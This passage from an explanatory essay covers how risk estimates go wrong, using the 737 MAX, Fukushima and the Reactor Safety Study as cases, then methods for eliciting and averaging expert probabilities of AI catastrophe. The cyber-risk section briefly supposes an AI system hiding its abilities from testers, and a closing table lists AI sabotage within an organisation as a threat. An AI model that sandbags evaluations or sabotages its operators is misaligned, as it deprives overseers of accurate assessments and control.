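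The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault in which the motor keeps turning the tail surface, and would follow the usual procedure. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, allowed about four seconds for this. A panel of aviation authorities later looked for studies to support the guidance on reaction times and found none.

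Boeing tested its pilots in a simulator, but the test only moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and did not simulate the broken sensor. In flight, the broken sensor also makes the control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and sets off airspeed and altitude warnings. The test pilots therefore had one clear problem to solve, rather than the several that the accident crews faced at once.

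Some of Boeing's engineers had seen signs of trouble. Most of the evidence comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In November 2012, an engineer described a simulator session in which one pilot, with a colleague's help, dealt with the runaway in about four seconds. Another pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the rating to catastrophic, since some pilots might not react quickly enough. Boeing rated the failure "hazardous" for that manoeuvre, reasoning that pilots would be trained and work as a team. It repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of sending any of them to the FAA.

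The manoeuvre in that session was a steadily tightening turn, beyond normal passenger flying, so the result did not directly contradict the "major" rating. But it showed that a professional test pilot could miss the four-second mark by a wide margin. The session also took place before March 2016, when Boeing made MCAS stronger by letting it work at lower speeds and turn the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Boeing's pilots repeated the simulator assessment after this change, and the rating stayed the same.

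In December 2015, another engineer asked in writing whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. In June 2016, after a test pilot found that MCAS was undoing his corrections, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a meeting a week later concluded that the problem did not require a redesign. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

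The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* reports that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash. In a later review, the FAA concluded that even an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment.

Three crews are known to have faced the fault. The first, on the flight before the Indonesian crash, used cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The next crew, in the same aircraft, countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and the flight data suggest they later switched the motor back on. The NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed.

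### A projection of 15 crashes

After the first crash, the FAA made its own estimate using a standard method for calculating the risk from safety problems in aircraft already in service, which the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes. In December 2018, the FAA projected that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its lifetime and 2,921 people would die, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The projection was for a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gives the fleet's life as 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45.

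The FAA let the MAX keep flying. Eight days after the first crash, it had issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser. It expected Boeing to fix the software by July 2019. The second crash came three months after the analysis. Between the two crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis. The staff never found out which senior officials had seen the analysis.

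The FAA's estimate of about 15 crashes was for a much larger fleet over several decades, which makes it less surprising that the agency did so little. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15.4 accidents amount to one in about 9,400 aircraft-years. At that rate, 387 aircraft would have about a 2% chance of an accident in the seven months before the expected fix, so by its own figures the FAA was accepting that risk. It is unclear whether officials reasoned this way.

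The weak point was the assumption that only 1 in 100 crews would fail to respond correctly. By December 2018 two crews had faced the fault, and one had crashed. The table shows how the results change if the number of accidents is proportional to the share of crews who fail.

| Crews who fail to respond correctly | Fatal accidents over the fleet's life | Chance of an accident within seven months |
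|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 21% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 70% |

Two crews are far too few to establish the true share, but the MAX's brief record also suggested a high one. The fleet had grown from nothing to about 240 aircraft in the 17 months before the first crash. If it grew steadily, it had accumulated about 170 aircraft-years, so the crash came around 50 times sooner than the FAA's rate implied. One accident is weak evidence of a rate, particularly when it is the reason for the analysis, but a gap this large should have led the FAA to question the 1 in 100 figure.

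Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, explained to The Columbian how such a number can arise. While analyzing a different problem, he asked several FAA pilots how often a crew would respond wrongly. Their answers varied enormously, and he settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable average. The method, he said, "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's steps after the accidents followed its own process, HSToday reports. Press accounts of the review disagree about whether the FAA overruled its own staff in the days after the second crash. According to The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges*, managers overruled engineers who had concerns. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the FAA was waiting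 for better data and did not override any internal recommendation.

### Fukushima

Engineers at TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's east coast, produced an alarming tsunami estimate that turned out to be close to the truth. The plant was prepared for a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres. In 2002, the Japanese government's earthquake research body estimated a 20% chance of a magnitude 8.2 earthquake within 30 years somewhere along the Japan Trench, an undersea fault zone that runs past Fukushima. In March 2008, TEPCO used this forecast to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, according to 失敗学会, a Japanese association that studies failures. Japan Press Weekly reports a range of 8.4 to 15.7 metres for TEPCO's results.

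The result reached at least one senior person. Masao Yoshida, who managed the plant during the accident, had headed the department responsible for the calculation in 2008, according to Beyond Nuclear's *Tepco ignored 2008 warning about tsunami risk at Fukushima Daiichi* (2011), a campaign group's summary of a Guardian report. Government investigators later found that TEPCO did not use the calculation in its tsunami defences, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011). The company explained that it needed to check the accuracy of the results. It gave them to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011 and planned to finish a new assessment in October.

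The tsunami came four days later. TEPCO's *Results of the investigation regarding tsunami arrived in Fukushima Daiichi* (2011) records that water reached 14 to 15 metres above the local reference level and stood four to five metres deep around the main buildings. The plant lost the power it needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO at first called the size of the tsunami unpredictable.

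There were real grounds for doubting the 2008 figure. TEPCO had based it on a hypothetical earthquake off Fukushima, modelled on one known from further north. The calculated height matched the actual one partly by luck, because the 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9 and released more than ten times as much energy as the one TEPCO had assumed. But even the bottom of the calculated range was well above 5.7 metres, so a more accurate calculation for the same earthquake would probably still have shown that the plant was in danger. The remaining uncertainty was whether such an earthquake could happen there, and the government's researchers had already concluded that it could.

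Like the FAA, TEPCO may have thought the risk was low enough to wait. A 20% chance over 30 years is about 0.7% a year, or 2% over the three years between the calculation and the accident. The chance for the part of the trench nearest Fukushima would have been lower. But the FAA was waiting for a repair it expected within months, while TEPCO, after three years, had set a date only for another assessment.

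### The Reactor Safety Study

In the US, outsiders found the faults in a nuclear risk estimate before any reactor disaster had exposed them. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes his work as the first probabilistic risk assessment of its kind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the AEC as regulator, published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Its best-known result was that a reactor's core had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting each year.

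Rasmussen's team used event trees and fault trees to break an accident down into steps. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

Suppose a reactor needs at least one of two pumps for emergency cooling, and each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. But a fire or a maintenance mistake could disable both at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If that happens 1 time in 1,000, the chance of losing both pumps rises to about 1 in 900, eleven times the first estimate. The probability of a common-cause failure is hard to estimate because there is little data.

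People inside the AEC had misgivings early on. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser, was persuaded by Rasmussen's approach but uneasy about it. The agency's regulatory staff described their reservations about the methodology in a section of the *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974), the AEC's comments on the draft. After the study was published, Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his own doubts, especially about the executive summary. In July 1977, the NRC set up a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist. Its seven members were chosen for their technical expertise and their wide range of views on nuclear safety.

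Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues spent a year reviewing the study's data, statistics and reasoning for their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). They approved of the basic method but found that the error bounds on the probabilities were in general "greatly understated". The data were often inadequate, the analysts could not quantify common-cause failures properly, and some of the statistical methods were wrong. They were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed.

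Lewis and colleagues found errors in both directions and could not tell whether Rasmussen's study had put the risk too high or too low. Some of its choices tended to overstate the risk. For example, it gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, and it often used the cautious assumptions customary in regulation. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the electricity industry funds, replied that the study's risk figures were probably too high and at worst too low by a factor of less than four (*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*). Lewis said on television that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, *Nuclear Reactors*).

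When error margins are too narrow, the risk can be much higher than the central estimate. Suppose the chance of a meltdown is equally likely to be 1 in 200,000, 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000 a year. Someone certain of the middle value would put the risk at 1 in 20,000, but the average is about 1 in 5,400, nearly four times as high, because the worst possibility contributes most of the risk. Anyone who accepted the Lewis group's criticism therefore had reason to worry more, even though the group had not raised the central estimate.

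The NRC responded on 18 January with a policy statement (NRC, 1979). It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. But it kept the method, and in 1989 it had outside experts review the draft of a successor study.

Outside review had corrected the published claim, but too late to change how the reactors were run. Ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A stuck valve had leaked cooling water, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply. The study had identified small leaks and human errors as important sources of risk, and the Lewis group had complained that the NRC gave them too little priority in its research and regulation.

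The group could criticize the study because it had access to the workings, although it found the study "inscrutable" and very hard to follow. The National Academies panel that reviewed the FAA's risk method in 2022 had less information, because the FAA refused to discuss its 2018 analysis of the MAX. The panel could recommend better methods, including the nuclear regulator's, but could not determine where the 2018 estimate had gone wrong.

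### The warnings that nobody investigates

Investigators went through the files at Boeing and TEPCO because disasters had happened. The House committee's staff received about 600,000 pages of records. That many pages from any large engineering project would probably include a message from someone asking whether a part could fail. To find out whether the emails about MCAS were unusual, investigators would have to search the records of an aircraft that never crashed, and people seldom have a reason to fund such a search.

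Suppose 1,000 organisations each receive an accurate internal warning of a 2% risk and decide to wait. About 20 of them have a disaster, and an inquiry finds an ignored warning in every case. The other 980 made the same decision, but the only record of it is in their own files. Someone who read only the inquiry reports would conclude that ignoring a warning nearly always ends badly, when it does so 1 time in 50. They might also conclude that the 2% estimate was far too low.

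Warnings that an organisation acts on are just as hard to count. If TEPCO had built a higher sea wall in 2009 and no tsunami had come, people might now cite the wall as an example of wasted money.

The FAA's accident projections for other aircraft might allow a fairer comparison. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said that FAA analyses similar to the one for the MAX had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents, Marco News reports. He meant that the MAX was exceptional, but his remark also implies that the FAA has made a number of such projections. Anyone with access to all of them could compare them with the accidents that followed. The comparison would include successes as well as failures, because the FAA made each projection before anyone knew the outcome.

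Of the three cases, only the Reactor Safety Study was reviewed because of political controversy rather than an accident. It is also the only one in which the reviewers could not say whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. One case cannot show that understated risk is less common when no disaster has prompted the review, but it is a reason not to generalise from Boeing and TEPCO.

These cases and the shuttle show that serious errors can persist despite competent engineers, formal methods and a regulator. They also show where to look for such errors, such as in an untested assumption that people will step in when a machine fails. They can't show how often organisations understate risk, because the same few disasters could have occurred whether 1% or 50% of official estimates were too low. They also don't provide a correction factor. The shuttle engineers' estimate was too low by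 a factor of about ten, but that is no reason to multiply an AI company's estimate by ten.

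## How probabilities are drawn from experts

The former FAA engineer Robert Jones settled on a probability of 1 in 100 after asking several pilots, without following a fixed procedure. Risk analysts use a structured procedure, called elicitation, when an event is too rare or too new to count, and AI catastrophes are both. The procedure deserves as much scrutiny as the experts, because the same people can produce very different numbers depending on how an analyst asks the question and combines the answers.

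### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method early in the Cold War. The organiser sends every expert the same questions, and each expert replies separately with an estimate and reasons. The organiser then circulates these without names, and the experts may revise their answers. There are usually two or three rounds. Anonymity means nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) adds that the rounds can clear up disagreements that come only from different readings of a definition. But convergence alone doesn't show whether the experts learned something or just conformed to the group.

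The IDEA protocol takes its name from the words investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a modified Delphi process. Each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate. The experts then discuss their estimates as a group, and each makes a second private estimate. The organiser combines only the second estimates, so experts can learn from the discussion without having to agree.

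To curb overconfidence, the protocol requires experts to give four numbers for each estimate. Suppose the question is how many crews out of 100 would respond wrongly if MCAS activated by mistake. An expert might give 2 as the lowest plausible number, 40 as the highest and 10 as a best guess, with 80% confidence that the truth lies between 2 and 40. An analyst who heard only the best guess would not know that the expert also considered 40 plausible.

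Organisers of both procedures often give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke designed his classical model to give more weight to experts who do well on a test. The analyst prepares questions from the same field to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts don't, such as how many pumps of a certain type failed in a past year. For each one, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. The expert's weight then depends on a calibration score *C* and an information score *I*:

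weight = *C* × *I* if *C* ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

*C* = P(χ² ≥ 2*n* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*))

Here *n* is the number of test questions. The expert's three values divide the possible answers to each question into four bands. The *pᵢ* are the shares of true answers that should fall in these bands in the long run if the expert is perfectly calibrated, which are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The *sᵢ* are the shares that actually fell there. The sum measures the mismatch between the two, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. *C* is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. *I* measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with a flat distribution over all plausible answers, and is higher for narrower ranges. The cut-off α excludes experts who are too badly calibrated. The analyst scales the remaining weights to add up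 to 1 and takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions for the questions that matter.

The table shows two invented experts who each answered 20 test questions.

| | True answers in the four bands | *C* | *I* | *C* × *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal result | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | | |
| Expert A | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 2 | 0.00028 |

Expert B gave more precise answers, but half of the true values fell outside the ranges that should have contained 90% of them. Expert A's opinion therefore gets over 2,000 times as much weight as B's, even before any cut-off is applied.

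Applying the model to AI catastrophes would require suitable test questions. An analyst can fairly test someone who estimates pump failure rates by asking about past failures of similar pumps, but there are no past AI takeovers to ask about. The analyst could instead test people on next year's cyberattacks or AI capabilities, but would have to assume that skill at those questions carries over to questions about AI catastrophes.

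### How the averaging rule changes the result

Suppose one expert puts a risk at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, like NASA's engineers and managers. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean adds the two and divides by 2. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root:

(0.01 + 0.00001) / 2 ≈ 0.005, or 1 in 200

√(0.01 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,200

The choice of rule changes the result by a factor of 16, even though both experts' estimates stay the same. The difference can be larger in a bigger group.

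| Experts' answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One says 1 in 100, one says 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 200 |
| One says 1 in 100, nine say 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nine say 1 in 100, one says 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 111 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |

The best rule for combining estimates depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them understands the system correctly and the analyst can't tell which, the arithmetic mean makes sense, because the higher figure contributes most of the risk, as in the reactor meltdown example. The geometric mean suits experts who are all making noisy guesses at the same quantity, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Some of the disagreement about AI is over whether the basic argument for danger is sound. This is closer to the first situation, so it favours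 the arithmetic mean. But the arithmetic mean lets one alarmed person largely determine the result for a group of ten, so a published average needs to come with the individual answers.

### Forecasters and specialists in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, counts 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. The institute paid participants for persuading others as well as for accuracy. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main median forecasts. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

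| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups had four months to persuade each other but hardly changed their estimates.

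There are reasons to discount each group's estimates. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the specialists dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in catastrophic risks. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war, so a person's general outlook probably influenced the answers. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on short-term questions, which may be poor preparation for forecasting a new technology over 78 years.

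Early results have not settled which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. An analyst who derived weights like Cooke's from those questions would therefore probably favour neither group as a whole. The people most and least worried about AI also gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-term questions, so even knowing all the answers would do little to show which camp is right about 2100. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests suit existential risk poorly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

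The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up LEAP, a three-year panel that surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Introducing LEAP* presents the early results, in which the experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how quickly.

Analysts of the 2022 answers also had to decide what to do with zeros, because a single zero makes the geometric mean of the whole group zero, even if everyone else answers 50%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares several averages of the tournament's extinction forecasts and leaves the zeros out of all of them. Zeros made up only 3% to 6% of answers, and superforecasters gave at least two thirds of them on each of the four questions. Omitting the zeros makes the geometric mean usable, but it also removes the answers of the most confident sceptics.

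### Percentages and odds

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the organisers asked people from the same group to answer in the form "1 in X" instead. The organisers first showed them ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, both more than half a million times lower.

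The typical graduate probably held neither view before the survey. The first puts extinction within a lifetime at 1 in 20, and the second makes it less likely than a given baby becoming president. We can't tell whether the format or the examples had more effect, because the organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time. Percentages may steer people towards whole numbers from 1 to 99, and examples of tiny probabilities may steer them towards tiny answers. A cleaner experiment would give both groups the same examples and vary only the format, so that the lightning example reads 0.0003% for one group and 1 in 300,000 for the other.

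One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants because most of the specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If a change of format lowered the AI specialists' 3% by a factor of 100, the result would be 0.03%, which few people would cite as grounds for alarm. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways of eliciting low probabilities among the institute's next research aims.

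Wording can also mislead the people who report the answers. The institute revised its report on LEAP to correct an error about how one question was framed. The question involved predicting other people's judgments.

### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds of questions between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. The survey covered 24 types of AI risk, but each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming the world carries on as now, and once assuming companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions.

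"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. The table gives the average probability that some of the risks would cause harm this severe.

| Risk | Business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
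| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

In the business-as-usual case, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated probability of 10% or more. With precautions, five were still above 10%, and all 24 were at least 5%.

These figures aren't comparable with Hubinger's "above 10%" for the death of all humans, because here a financial loss the size of Hurricane Katrina's, about $125 billion in 2005, counts as an AI catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that each year. They point out that forecasting tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%. The tournaments' death threshold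 is 800 times higher, so the two sets of results need not conflict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a LEAP survey that had separate questions about AI killing more than 10% of the world's population and about a smaller disaster.

The probabilities of the 18 risks also can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe. If each risk had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but could be as low as 10% if they all described the same few disasters. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and warn readers against inferring one.

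The answer format may have raised the numbers. An expert who had no idea and split the points evenly over the five levels would give 20% to "catastrophic", close to the highest averages in the table. Psychologists have found that people tend towards an even split when unsure. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, because the averages vary between risks and fall when the experts assume precautions, but a format with more levels of mild harm might well have produced lower figures. The experts also disagreed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were, which the averages don't show.

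Some experts had nominated themselves, and of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 took part. Those who worry about AI were probably more willing to take part in three rounds. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their experts, unlike superforecasters, had no record of accurate predictions. The study is better evidence of which risks specialists consider most serious than of how likely those risks are.

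### From benchmark scores to expected damage

A question such as "What is the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack?" requires an expert to consider attackers, defences and AI progress all at once. The nonprofit SaferAI has developed a method that breaks the question into smaller ones. Murray, Barrett and colleagues set it out in general terms, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. It has six steps:

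1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. Split the probability of success further into the stages of an attack.
3. Estimate each value for a world without useful AI, mostly from past attacks.
4. Choose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks for AI) that bear on each value.
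5. Ask experts how each value would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation to get the expected damage per year.

One of the nine scenarios is a criminal group that attacks small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 50 such groups each make 40 attempts a year, or 2,000 in all. Without AI, they get into the company's network in 10% of attempts, take control of it in half of those cases, and lock the files in 80% of the cases where they take control. So 4% of attempts succeed, or 80 a year. If each successful attack does $250,000 of damage, the total is $20 million a year.

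One parameter is the 10% chance of getting into the network. A relevant benchmark is BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws that an AI system has to find, exploit or repair. The analysts pick five of its tasks, ordered by difficulty. For each one, they ask experts: if this is the hardest task an AI system can solve, how often would a group with full access to the system get into the network? For the fourth task, an expert's best guess is 20%, with 80% confidence that the answer lies between 12% and 35%.

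The analysts treat the best guess as the most likely value and fit a curve to the range. Because the range extends further above the best guess than below it, the curve's average is about 23%. If nothing else changes, the expected damage rises from $20 million to $46 million. A second expert's curve averages 13%, which gives $26 million. Weighting the two experts equally gives $36 million. The full method varies the other parameters too. The simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's curves, multiplies the values and repeats this many times.

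The expected damage from such a simulation is an arithmetic mean across experts, which gives it the weakness described earlier. In the real ransomware scenario, the average risk was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a minority of very high values determined much of it.

The real study needed 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, covering ten parameters at five levels of difficulty. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Their estimates varied much more for open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and varied most for the hardest tasks. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower, which implied that AI would hinder the attackers. The team also tried replacing the experts with an AI model playing five different specialists. Its probabilities closely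 matched the humans', but its estimates for quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' figures for the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times higher than the model's.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated risk above the baseline. Those systems are now over a year old, but the method allows for progress because the experts also estimated the effect of AI that could solve harder tasks than any system could then. It doesn't cover systems that have gone beyond the hardest of those tasks. It also depends on accurate test results. If an AI system hid its abilities, or testers failed to bring them out, that one error would make every parameter too low.

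Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and warn that the method probably understates rare, extreme losses, which matter most for catastrophic risk. But a critic who rejects the total can find the parameter responsible and dispute it, which isn't possible with a p(doom) given as a single number.

### Whether to give a probability at all

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability is the wrong way to express this much ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You could put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, based on those three sides. But you know of only one star among six sides, so the evidence directly supports just 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides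 could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers measures your ignorance, and it would disappear if you saw the other sides.

Lohn suggests that AI experts divide their judgment into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*) and ignorance (*I*), which add up to 1. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and the probability is *C* / (*C* + *N*). An expert who gives a 25% probability could mean either of these:

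| *C* | *N* | *I* | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The expert in the second row knows almost nothing. If a little new evidence changed *C* and *N* to 0.002 each, that expert's probability would double to 50%, while the same evidence would hardly affect the first expert. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell the two experts apart. Lohn therefore recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe happening.

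Ignorance may also explain some apparent disagreements. In one study that Lohn cites, a group worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows mathematically that the two groups could have had the same Belief and differed only in how much evidence they saw against a catastrophe, but nobody asked them whether this was so.

Belief and Plausibility do not remove the problem of averaging. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each judgment is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because neither has any evidence against a catastrophe. If they are instead certain to the remaining 85% and 80% that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule. Lohn admits that no rule is always best and that some give paradoxical results. Experts also have less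 practice with these quantities than with probabilities, so their answers could be less accurate.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defends probabilities differently. It treats a probability as a model's prediction and argues that the old worry about one event belonging to many classes, each with its own frequency, is not really a problem. On this view, two experts can both give legitimate numbers from different models, but neither number means much until the expert who gave it describes the model.

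Another reply to Lohn, a practical one, is that decisions imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a precaution costing $1 billion would remove the risk entirely. A company that weighs the whole loss and still refuses to pay is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 1,000. Belief and Plausibility don't settle the decision. With the second expert's figures, a manager who acted on Belief would pay up to $1 billion, and one who acted on Plausibility would pay almost $1 trillion. Each would in effect have chosen a probability. Raftery (2014), in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, reviewed five practical forecasting problems and found that the probability of the bad outcome is often among the most useful summaries. But Raftery also stressed that trust in such forecasts depends on calibration, which nobody can check for AI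 catastrophes.

The reply is correct, but a decision reveals less than a stated estimate would. The company's refusal shows only that it thinks the risk is below some threshold, which depends on how much of the loss it counts. If it would bear only $10 billion of the $1 trillion loss, it might refuse to pay even at a risk of nearly 10%.

Many decisions don't require a single probability. If experts' estimates run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, a precaution that removes the risk of a $1 trillion loss is worth between $10 million and $10 billion. Whichever expert is right, the precaution is worth buying if it costs less than $10 million and not if it costs more than $10 billion. The company needs to settle on one probability only when the price falls between those figures, and its choice of averaging rule can then determine the decision. At a price of $1 billion, the precaution is worth buying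 if the company uses the arithmetic mean of the two extremes, 1 in 200, but not if it uses the geometric mean, 1 in 3,200.

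## How a developer reaches the verdict "low risk"

Anthropic reaches its verdicts mainly by argument. Its staff describe a threat, collect evidence about the models and safeguards, make a series of claims, and then choose a word to describe the remaining risk. They publish no probability, so readers have to follow the argument to judge whether the word fits.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in February, covers four threats:

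| Threat | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model within an organisation | Very low but not negligible |
| AI that automates research and development | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

### The February verdict on sabotage

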